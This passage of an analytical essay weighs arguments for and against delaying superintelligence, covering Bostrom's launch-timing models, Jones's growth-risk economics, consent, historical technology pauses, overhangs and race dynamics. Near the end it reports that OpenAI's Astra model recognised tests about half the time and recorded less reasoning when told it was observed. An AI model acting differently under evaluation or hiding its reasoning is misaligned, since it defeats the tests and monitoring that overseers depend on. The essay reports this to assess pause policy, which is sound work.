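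A critic in his mid-twenties told Barnett that a delay seemed to be in his interest, since he was very unlikely to die soon. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, roughly the same as Barnett's estimate of the chance that AI will kill him in that time. He also asked whether the critic had any old relatives he cared about.

The critic then estimated his own chance of dying within 20 years at 1.5 to 3 per cent, much of it from accidents and suicide, which he thought AI might reduce but wouldn't eliminate. He put his chance of dying because of AI above 4 per cent. He concluded that waiting was better for him, at least if it would make AI much safer.

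They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, but Barnett also mixes up two periods. The 4.3 per cent covers 20 years, while a two-year delay exposes the man to only two years of ordinary danger. The relevant comparison is between his risk of dying in those two years and how much the delay would reduce the danger from AI.

### The old and the young

People of different ages should want different launch dates. In the worked example, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying within a year, roughly that of an American man of 85, should wait only about four months and accept a risk of 48 per cent. At a yearly death rate of 5 per cent, the best wait is a little over four years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a yearly chance of dying as low as Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should wait while the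 risk is still falling, however slowly, until ageing starts to raise her chance of dying.

Sick, poor or miserable people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many moral philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom points out that this view would favour an earlier launch. He adds that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

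But the badly off gain only if the treatments reach them. If a tenth of humanity got 1,400-year lives and everyone else kept their usual 40, the average would be 176 years. The formula gives the same average for a one-in-ten chance that the treatments work for everybody, even though in the first case nine out of ten people would face the risk of extinction with no medical benefit to themselves.

What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view would favour a much later launch. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far past that age isn't much better than reaching it. The old have already had nearly everything a long life can give, while the young could lose decades. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that a healthy 150-year-old with living friends would still want to live.

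He supports this with a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to be in excellent health for the rest of it. The patients clearly valued staying alive, as he says. But a patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve is treating a year in excellent health as at most about 9 per cent better than a year as he is. So the study fits badly with the idea that the old and sick would gladly gamble the time they have for a better life. (Life after superintelligence might of course offer much more than good health.)

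Concern for other people reduces the conflict. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He also worries that the people who choose the date will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of leaders could have reasons to delay the launch again.

### People who would refuse the operation

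Häggström thinks most people would be astonished by the gamble. He says an ordinary person would not accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He was 58 when he wrote this, so according to Bostrom's model he should have been keener than most people to develop advanced AI quickly.

Bostrom's allowance for caution is far too small to explain such a refusal. In the now-or-never model, without discounting, it lowers the limit only from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent. Either people would change their minds if they understood the offer, or they care about things the model leaves out.

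The first possibility has some merit. People give poor answers to questions about situations they have never faced, and many who say they wouldn't want to live to 1,000 may be imagining nine centuries of old age. Patients who know they are dying also accept dangerous operations. But most people don't think of themselves as dying patients. The model treats a healthy 30-year-old as terminally ill because he will probably die in 50 years, but he may reasonably feel he still has plenty of time before he needs to gamble.

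The second possibility is also plausible. Parents want their children to grow up, and many people don't want the world to end or to change beyond recognition. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. His models count the years people live and how good those years are, so they leave out whatever else people value.

The paper's calculation misses important differences between outcomes, as one of its footnotes shows. The footnote says that P(doom) could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that killing 97 per cent of people for certain, to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, would then score the same as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find the first option monstrous, but the second is worse in one way, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

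Bostrom answered that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. This reply is sensible, but it means that calculations of life expectancy cannot by themselves determine whether a launch is permissible.

The models also make death the worst possible result. Another critic worried that a partly successful launch could leave a few people in permanent control of everyone else, with the power to keep them alive and suffering. If such a life were as bad as the hoped-for life is good, a 10 per cent chance of the bad life would cancel out a 10 per cent chance of the good one. Anyone who thinks such an outcome is likely should accept much less risk than the formulas allow.

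### Nobody has consented

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but a few companies building superintelligence would impose its risks on eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of those companies. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, an omission he says "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset".

He asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. This is weaker than the medical rule, which requires each patient's own consent. But governments do impose some risks by majority decision, for example when they set speed limits, and it's hard to see another way to choose a launch date that people would accept. Half the world's population is under about 31, so such a vote might well favour the long waits that suit the young.

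Accelerationists reply that people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. One defender of Bostrom's paper compared an enforced pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. His opponent thought it was more like a scientist retiring a year before she would have found a cure. We may wish she had kept working, but she didn't kill the patients who die of the disease.

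Neither comparison quite fits. A government that orders companies to stop is doing more than declining to help, so it owes an explanation to the people who might have lived. But unlike the gunman, who stops an operation on one willing patient, the government would be stopping one that could also kill everyone else in the hospital, including people who had refused it.

Consent also has to be informed, and no one can yet tell people the odds. Experts disagree enormously about the risk, and the size of the medical benefit is nearly as uncertain. Gathering better information would take time, and so would holding a vote. Under the timing rule, with a death rate of 0.8 per cent and a launch risk of 10 per cent, a year spent asking people is equivalent to adding about 0.65 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the world's people would rather accept that loss than have someone else decide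 for them, life expectancy alone does not justify overruling them.

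## Sixth argument: a world without advanced AI is a loss

Someone who is content to die at 85 can still object to a world that never builds advanced AI. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, thousands of diseases have no treatment, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Giving up on superintelligence would leave these problems in place, so accelerationists deny that giving it up would make the world safe. They make three claims about what civilisation would lose.

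1. Growth and discovery would be slower.
2. The world would stay exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI could reduce.
3. A delay that people meant to be temporary might never end.

The first two losses grow with the length of the delay. If the third claim is true, even someone who wants a two-year pause has to justify the effects of a permanent ban.

### How much risk is growth worth?

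Suppose that advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10. A two-year delay would leave people about 14 per cent poorer at every later date than with no delay. That is a large loss, but their incomes would still grow by 10 per cent a year once the delay ended. Under a permanent ban, incomes after 40 years would be 2.2 times today's instead of 45 times.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction could be worth taking for growth like this. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone (a number he made up). Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

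As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra income. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, and economists infer from what people pay to avoid small dangers that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption. In the model, growth is ten times the yearly risk, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

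How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income declines. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. On a common assumption under which satisfaction from extra income declines faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't start at all in either case.

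Jones's second model is closer to a launch of superintelligence, because people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest risk that his imaginary planner should accept. Each row uses a different value for a standard measure of how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In the last two columns, AI also halves everyone's yearly chance of dying.

| Measure | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
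|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (slow) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 (fast) | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

In the middle row, infinite wealth is worth only a 7 per cent risk because satisfaction has a ceiling, and the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Infinite wealth would supply the last seventh. With Jones's discounting, ordinary growth would eventually supply half of that anyway, which leaves a fourteenth, or about 7 per cent.

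In the same row, halving the death rate would be worth a risk of about 26 per cent even if AI did nothing for growth. Wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent. So unless the value of extra money falls very slowly as people get richer, longer life is most of what could justify a large gamble, and that is the fifth argument.

Poorer people have more to gain. By the same formula, someone who lives on half the American average and has the preferences in the middle row should accept a 14 per cent risk for infinite wealth. Jones argues more generally that rich people should be much less willing to gamble than poor people. This is a problem for rich people who fear an AI catastrophe and want to delay AI on everyone's behalf.

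In the model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the distant future raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any one time, for ever. In Jones's simplest example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. Someone who adds up everybody's well-being would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to bring this about.

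Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, all these limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until the risk can't go any lower and then apply the limits. An extension of his model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma'*, lets society choose how long to pause. Its author found a coding error in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause is best in certain cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) goes further, with some scenarios in which a typical person would prefer that nobody ever developed AI powerful enough to transform the economy.

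### Getting through a dangerous period

The second claim is that the world is already dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who is now an investor, wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", a line quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. His argument has two parts.

The first part of the argument is that slower progress keeps humanity in danger for longer. Humanity knows how to make nuclear weapons and may soon know how to make terrible viruses, but it doesn't yet have good defences against either. Suppose that getting through this dangerous period takes 100 years at the present speed, with a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year. Humanity then has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the period lasts only 50 years and the chance rises to about 90 per cent. If progress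 stops permanently halfway through, the danger never ends, and humanity's chance of surviving another thousand years is about 14 per cent.

The second part is that rich people value their lives more and can more easily afford to protect them. Aschenbrenner argued, in an essay quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that faster growth would therefore make societies spend more on safety sooner. The danger would rise and then fall, as air pollution has in many industrialised countries.

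James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, applied this to AI in *AI acceleration* and compared faster progress to hurrying through a dangerous area. Hurrying helps when the danger depends on how long you are exposed, as it does under sniper fire, but it doesn't make a minefield any safer.

Most of the risk in building superintelligence seems to come from the step itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) discuss this kind of risk, called transition risk, in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If each new technology brings a fixed risk when first developed, the speed of development doesn't change the total risk, and stopping is the safest course. They conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. Governments might respond to faster progress with stricter precautions, which could make speed safer, but other plausible models would give a different answer.

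Their own numbers are also a reason for caution. In one illustration, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run, and leaping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises this by 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1 per cent risk of extinction, it would do more harm than good. But a superintelligence might do much more than save ten years, and if it ended the danger completely, humanity should accept a risk of up to 35 per cent rather than never build it.

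In the simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument, humanity must cross the peak of danger sooner or later, so a quick crossing is better however high the peak is. A reader quoted in that section suspected that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. The height does matter if people can stop before the peak or use the time to lower it, and doomers think they can do both.

Other critics dispute the part about money. According to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's original model treats safety policy as one rational decision by the whole world. Real governments compete, and each would like the others to pay for safety. A summary of *High risk, low reward* gives a different objection from its author, the philosopher David Thorstad. He thinks the model ties danger to how much people consume, when the worst dangers probably come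 from technology itself. People could then become rich enough to want safety without knowing how to get it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. They also assume all technologies speed up together. A pause on superintelligence that left vaccine research alone would be very different from the general stagnation they warn about. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that anyone who shares Andreessen's hostility to heavy AI regulation needs other reasons for it. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high.

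### How long should humanity wait?

Bostrom planned to work out the best launch date for humanity's survival as well as for people alive today, but left it for a later paper that he says he may never write. Binder's simple model of deployment risk covers part of what he left out. It finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving, without considering wealth or length of life.

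Suppose the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and a successful launch ends that background risk. The timing rule from the fifth argument applies, with humanity's yearly chance of extinction replacing a person's yearly chance of dying. In the first year, waiting gains about 5 percentage points of safety and loses only 0.05, so the gain is about 100 times the loss.

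The advantage shrinks as AI gets safer. Once the transition risk is about 1 per cent, another year lowers it by only 0.1 points, which is also what the year's background risk takes away. With h for the background risk and r for the rate of safety progress, the best launch comes when the transition risk is

h ÷ (h + r) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent.

Getting there takes

(1 ÷ 0.1) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.0099) ≈ 39 years.

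(In the formula, progress is continuous. If the risk instead fell by exactly a tenth each year, the wait would be a little under 38 years.) Humanity's overall chance of survival is then about 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it launches at once. Launching ten years too early or too late would reduce that chance by less than one percentage point.

The next table keeps everything else the same and raises the background risk.

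| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 24 years | 5% | 85% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 3% | 8 years | 23% | 61% |
| 10% | none | 50% | 50% |

An accelerationist who wants an immediate launch on these grounds must therefore believe that the world is extraordinarily dangerous. Even a background extinction risk of 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Most of the disasters people rightly fear would not cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions and still leave survivors who rebuilt. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could kill everyone should be at least as doubtful that a virus could.

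The model is also biased in AI's favour because it assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. Criminals and armies might use even an aligned superintelligence to design weapons. If the launch only halved the background risk, waiting 46 years, until the transition risk was about half a per cent, would maximise humanity's expected lifespan. If AI made the background risk worse, launching it at any date would shorten that lifespan.

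Doomers can't treat the background risk as fixed either. During a long wait, some people would use existing AI to hack or to plan biological attacks. If this raised the background risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the best wait would be 15 years shorter. Anyone who proposes a 39-year delay should also have a plan for keeping the world reasonably safe in the meantime.

### Do blocked technologies stay blocked?

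Yudkowsky was an accelerationist for several years before he decided that alignment wouldn't happen automatically. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject a choice between building them now and never building them, and want people to take the time to do the job properly.

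Hanson objects that societies are bad at this kind of waiting. He says that people who feared big changes have often blocked them in some large region for a time, and that on average the region has fared quite badly as a result. Nearly every big change was unprecedented in some way, and most of today's doomers welcome the earlier ones. So he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad, and isn't satisfied with common ones such as its speed or the number of jobs it may take. He would deal with lost jobs through insurance and some of the worst scenarios through legal liability.

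Japan fits his description. From the 1630s its rulers severely restricted foreign trade and travel, and the country missed the early industrial revolution. They ended the policy because American warships arrived in 1853, not because they had judged the country ready.

Nuclear power is a better comparison, because safety was the issue. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, but the industry didn't recover when licensing resumed. No American reactor begun after the accident entered service until 2023, when one opened in Georgia. Meanwhile, smoke from coal-fired power stations killed people every year. France kept building reactors and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them.

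The pause was only one cause. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and building costs were rising sharply. But this hardly reassures anyone who worries that a pause could become permanent. A short pause can coincide with financial trouble, and the technology can then remain stalled without anyone deciding that it should.

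Supersonic flight shows how long a simple rule can last. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic, but it burned a lot of fuel, its tickets were very expensive, and it retired in 2003. President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban in 2025, after 52 years. Engineers had made progress on quieter designs by then, but few companies had much reason to build one while the most useful routes were illegal.

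Genetic engineering, by contrast, resumed after a pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the next February and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The US government issued safety rules in 1976 and approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976, lifted it about seven months later, and is now one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Temporarily blocking a technology therefore doesn't always ruin a region.

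The US government deliberately ended another pause in biology. In 2014 it stopped funding experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed funding under a new system of review. It imposed a new pause in 2025. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing AI once would make a second pause more likely, and counts this as an advantage, but an accelerationist would see it as a risk of pausing.

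Hanson's averages also leave out harms that never happened. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world, but very few of them were American. Americans could see that she had been right because other countries had allowed the drug. If an AI killed everyone, no region could learn from another's mistake, and blocking the AI in one region would not protect the people there.

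These cases are too few and too different to show how likely an AI pause would be to become permanent. The biologists had a specific question to answer, and once they had answered it, they could resume work with the cheap equipment already in their laboratories. Nuclear power needed vast investments that took decades to repay. Many people want to use AI, as with biology, but its largest projects are expensive, as with nuclear power.

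### Would a pause become an AI winter?

A pause might also last longer than intended if it ended the investment boom and led to an AI winter, a period when funding collapses, as it did after disappointment with AI in the late 1980s. Companies are now borrowing heavily to build data centres because they expect much better models. If a government forbade those models, lenders might refuse to finance more data centres and chip makers might turn to other customers. Engineers would find other jobs, and companies might not be ready to resume when the pause ended.

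*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) considers the economic effects of a hypothetical pause in which an international agency limits AI for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its former speed. The limits apply to data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Investors expect some progress to resume in 2030, but have little confidence that governments will allow full speed. Their doubts could deepen a slump, because a data centre that opens in 2030 is a poor investment if it may stand half empty.

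A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post points out that investment leaving one industry moves to the next-best one, so the money might go into houses or power stations instead. That limits the damage to the wider economy but doesn't help the AI industry restart.

Earlier AI winters came when the technology disappointed people, and they ended when it improved. After a pause, investors would already know that the technology worked and that customers wanted more of it. Companies could also keep selling the models they had, which would keep many chips in use and many engineers busy. A long winter is possible, but the history of AI doesn't make it the most likely result. Doomers might not mind a mild winter, since it would give safety researchers more time.

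On the impersonal view, whether a delay becomes permanent matters far more than how many years it lasts. If a civilisation never spread beyond Earth because it had given up on AI, that might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Suppose such a civilisation would be worth a tenth as much as a good future with AI, a number invented for illustration.

- If a pause would cut the transition risk from 50 per cent to 40, it is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below 20 per cent.
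- If it would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8, its chance of becoming permanent has to be below about 2.4 per cent.

So someone with a moderate P(doom) has good reason to ask how a pause would end. An accelerationist who counts only people alive today can't use this argument, because most of the loss falls on people who would never exist. They can still object that a permanent pause would deny people alive today cures and economic growth.

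The danger depends partly on how lawmakers write the rule. If a ban lasts until officials are satisfied, they may be as slow to lift it as Buterin thinks drug regulators are to approve drugs. If the rule expired after two years unless the legislature voted to renew it, supporters would have to make their case again. But a pause could then expire before anyone had made AI safe, so those who think alignment may take decades will not consider it much of a compromise.

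### What people could have in the meantime

A world that delayed superintelligence would still have AI. Businesses took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors, and many have barely begun to use existing language models. Researchers could also keep building narrow systems that predict the shapes of proteins or forecast the weather. In the growth example, if existing AI raised growth to 4 per cent during the two-year delay, people would end up about 11 per cent poorer than without the delay, instead of 14 per cent.

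But a pause might also slow useful AI. In the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one participant expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. The reply was that most supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which are also needed to train robots. More expensive chips would slow both robotics and advanced AI.

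How much a pause would harm useful AI depends on the kind of pause. If governments cut chip production, hospitals and robot makers would have to pay more for the remaining chips. If governments instead banned only the largest training runs, the biggest buyers would need fewer chips, and everyone else might get them more cheaply. The second method does less damage to useful AI, but it leaves more computing power available to anyone who wants to break the rules.

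### Is a forgone benefit a harm?

Barnett says a pause would cause grave harm by delaying medical progress. One critic replied that a pause would only fail to help people. Barnett answered that if he got cancer and somebody prevented the cure from arriving in time, he would be dead whether people called that harm or a failure to help.

Barnett and his critic use different baselines. Barnett compares a pause with a world where the government leaves AI companies alone. In that world the cures arrive, so stopping them makes patients worse off. His critic starts from the present, when no one has the cures yet. By that baseline, a pause takes nothing away, but launching a dangerous AI exposes everyone to a risk they don't face today.

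People who judge policies only by their results can ignore this dispute, because the same people live and die whichever baseline they choose. It matters to those who think causing harm is worse than failing to help. Suppose a delay would lose 10 units of benefit and prevent 8 units of expected harm from AI, and that causing harm counts double. Barnett's baseline treats the lost benefit as a harm, which counts as 20 and outweighs the 8 units prevented, so the delay is wrong. The delay is right on his critic's baseline, because the harm caused by launching AI counts as 16 and outweighs the 10 units gained.

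Neither baseline is obviously neutral. If doing nothing always counted as harmless, a government could ban vaccines and say it had only withheld a benefit. But if the standard were whatever companies would do without interference, a factory owner could complain that a law against dumping poison in the river had harmed his customers by raising his prices. Most people reject both conclusions. They think patients have a strong claim to a vaccine that works and factory owners have no claim to poison their neighbours, so they judge the product's safety before they choose a baseline.

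## What a delay would achieve

All six arguments involve weighing the drawbacks of a delay against the safety it would bring, but the calculations so far simply use an assumed rate of safety progress. In the worked example for people alive today, research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the true rate is close to zero, accelerationists can win the arguments about cures and growth without settling whose lives count. If it is high, even someone who cares only about people alive today may want to wait for a while.

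Risk doesn't have to fall very fast to justify a delay. Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher who divided the danger from AI into six steps, now works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. His March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, applies much the same timing rule as Bostrom and finds that waiting another year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that yearly reduction for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

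### Does time make AI safer?

Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount. Hanson is sceptical too, because he thinks people learn to control a technology mostly by working with it. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut the risk by half or more, because researchers would get far more safety work done before the dangerous step.

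Halving the risk in five years means removing about 13 per cent of the remaining risk each year, a little more than in the worked example. If only living people count and 0.75 per cent of them die each year, a five-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile only if the risk starts above roughly 7 per cent. Barnett's estimate for extinction is about 4 per cent, so he could accept Greenblatt's rate and still reject the pause. For someone who starts at 30 per cent, the pause would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, while less than 4 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes during it.

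Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but give two reasons why slowing down might not help alignment. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weak ones may not apply to strong ones. Powerful systems can also do some of the research themselves. If alignment research depends on progress in AI, a pause in AI would delay alignment research too.

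But researchers can study an existing system without developers hurrying on to the next one. A company that spends a year with each model instead of four months has three times as long to find out what is wrong with it. So Hanson's point is a strong objection to a pause that begins while models are still too weak to teach researchers much, but a much weaker objection to pacing, which gives people more time with each new system. Even with pacing, researchers would probably find the easiest problems first and learn less from each extra month.

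There is little direct evidence of how fast the risk of catastrophe is falling. In a study from August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems doing alignment research had mitigated ten target failures. This matters because Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow to do the job alone. But success against ten chosen failures doesn't measure how fast the overall risk is falling, because the worst failures may be ones that nobody has noticed or that a model hides. People also have to trust the AI systems that do the research.

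In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and over 100 more will follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic clearly used the time for safety and security work, but the number of repairs doesn't show how many faults remain, and fixing a computer network is easier than aligning a superintelligence.

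Some doomers also expect slow progress on alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says he doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. He concludes that the world needs many years of slowdown. Barnett has a similar doubt but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the risk is much lower.

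### Why a late pause is worth more

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to vary. In Phase 1 of his model, general AI doesn't exist yet, so researchers must work on its weaker predecessors without knowing which methods will produce it. He expects moderate progress in this phase. Phase 2, which has four stages, begins when a developer could deploy general AI but holds it back.

- For a few weeks or months, progress is very rapid, because researchers can at last examine the real system and raise its abilities slowly while they watch for failures.
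- For about a year, progress is still fast. The most obvious problems are gone, but the system helps with the research.
- For several years, progress returns to roughly its Phase 1 speed.
- After that it is very slow, and depends on fundamental research or entirely new designs.

Nobody can measure these rates before the system exists, so the stages are informed guesses. An example with invented numbers shows why they matter. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today, general AI is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, researchers remove 30 per cent of the remaining risk in three months and another 30 per cent of what is left over the next year. After that, the rate returns to 5 per cent a year.

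| Plan | General AI exists | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 5 | Year 5 | 39% |
| Two extra years of research beforehand | Year 7 | Year 7 | 35% |
| Two-year pause afterwards | Year 5 | Year 7 | 18% |
| Hurry, then pause for two years | Year 3 | Year 5 | 20% |

A two-year delay lowers the risk by 4 percentage points if it comes before general AI and by about 20 if it comes after. In the last row, developers reach general AI two years early, pause for two years, and still launch on the original date, with about half the original risk. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards general AI and slowing down at the end. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

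AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the arguments people give against slowing down. If safety work is best done just before a dangerous system is built, the best strategy may be to get as close to building it as possible and then stop.

The developer would find it hard to pause, because it would have to hold back perhaps the most valuable product ever made just when its rivals were about to build their own. If the hurried developers in the table launched in year 3 without pausing, the risk would be 43 per cent, which is worse than with no delay at all. If developers who take their time have a 60 per cent chance of pausing for two years, and those who race have only a 20 per cent chance, the average risk is about 26 per cent for the first group and 38 per cent for the second. Racing ahead in order to pause later is therefore a bad plan if it makes developers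 less willing to pause.

A company with a lead can pause alone until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. Such a pause could help a lot in the first stage. In the example, pausing for just three months after general AI arrives in year 5 would cut the risk from 39 per cent to 27 per cent. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. Extending the pause through the next year of fast progress would require rivals to stop too.

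Arranging a delay could take years. Governments would have to negotiate, hire inspectors and win over the public, and a company would have to persuade thousands of employees while protecting the model from theft. If this work starts only once general AI exists, the best months for research may be over before anyone reaches an agreement. Carlsmith therefore wants people to start "building the brakes" now, so they can use them if the evidence gets worse. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* says the letter that AI company staff signed in July contains the same idea.

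A pause can also come too early. Bostrom worries that if an early pause seems to have been pointless, people will refuse a later one that would have done much more good. Carlsmith doubts that a single pause is the right model. He would rather set a safety standard for every new level of ability, and have developers stop whenever they can't meet it and continue when they can.

### Letting tests set the date

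Nobody will know the true risk when general AI arrives, so Bostrom also considers a developer who learns about it from tests. The developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely, and runs a new test each time safety work has removed another 20 per cent of the risk. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of catastrophe.

The seven levels average 50 per cent. Even before counting the benefit of the safety work, one pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 20 per cent, and two passes in a row lower it to 12. One failure raises it to 80. A developer willing to launch at a 15 per cent risk would go ahead after two passes, but keep working if the first test failed. A fixed two-year pause would hold back a fairly safe system too long and might release a very dangerous one too early. Deciding by test results avoids some of both mistakes,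 though tests this crude are poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

The rule also requires that systems behave no better for testers than they otherwise would. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If a general AI did the same, and always passed the tests it recognised, one pass would lower the estimated risk from 50 per cent to only 40, instead of 20. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading, which weakens the other main method of checking.

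Developers also have to act on test results. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If a rule had required evidence of safety, OpenAI would have had to wait longer. OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

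### Stored-up computing power

A pause might make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training stronger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they could use all the extra chips and better methods as soon as the pause ends. AI researchers call this buildup an overhang.

Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every year during a two-year pause, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. By the end of the pause, there are 4 times as many chips, and each does the work of 8. The first model after the pause could use 32 times as much effective computing power as the last model before it. Bostrom worries that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because nobody would have had a chance to adapt to intermediate models.

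The present boom began with something similar. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Companies could easily use such chips for AI. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

But a pause wouldn't put AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Without one, companies would have had the same 32-fold increase by the same date, and probably more, because a pause makes investors less keen to buy chips and leaves researchers with fewer experiments to learn from. The pause removes the steps in between, but governments could put those back. If they let the largest training run double every three months after the pause, companies would take 15 months to use up the 32-fold increase.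 This would lengthen the delay and require rules that outlast the pause. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that ends all at once, but a much weaker one to pacing.

### Would rivals wait?

Many people think countries are in the same prisoner's dilemma as AI companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with scores for two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

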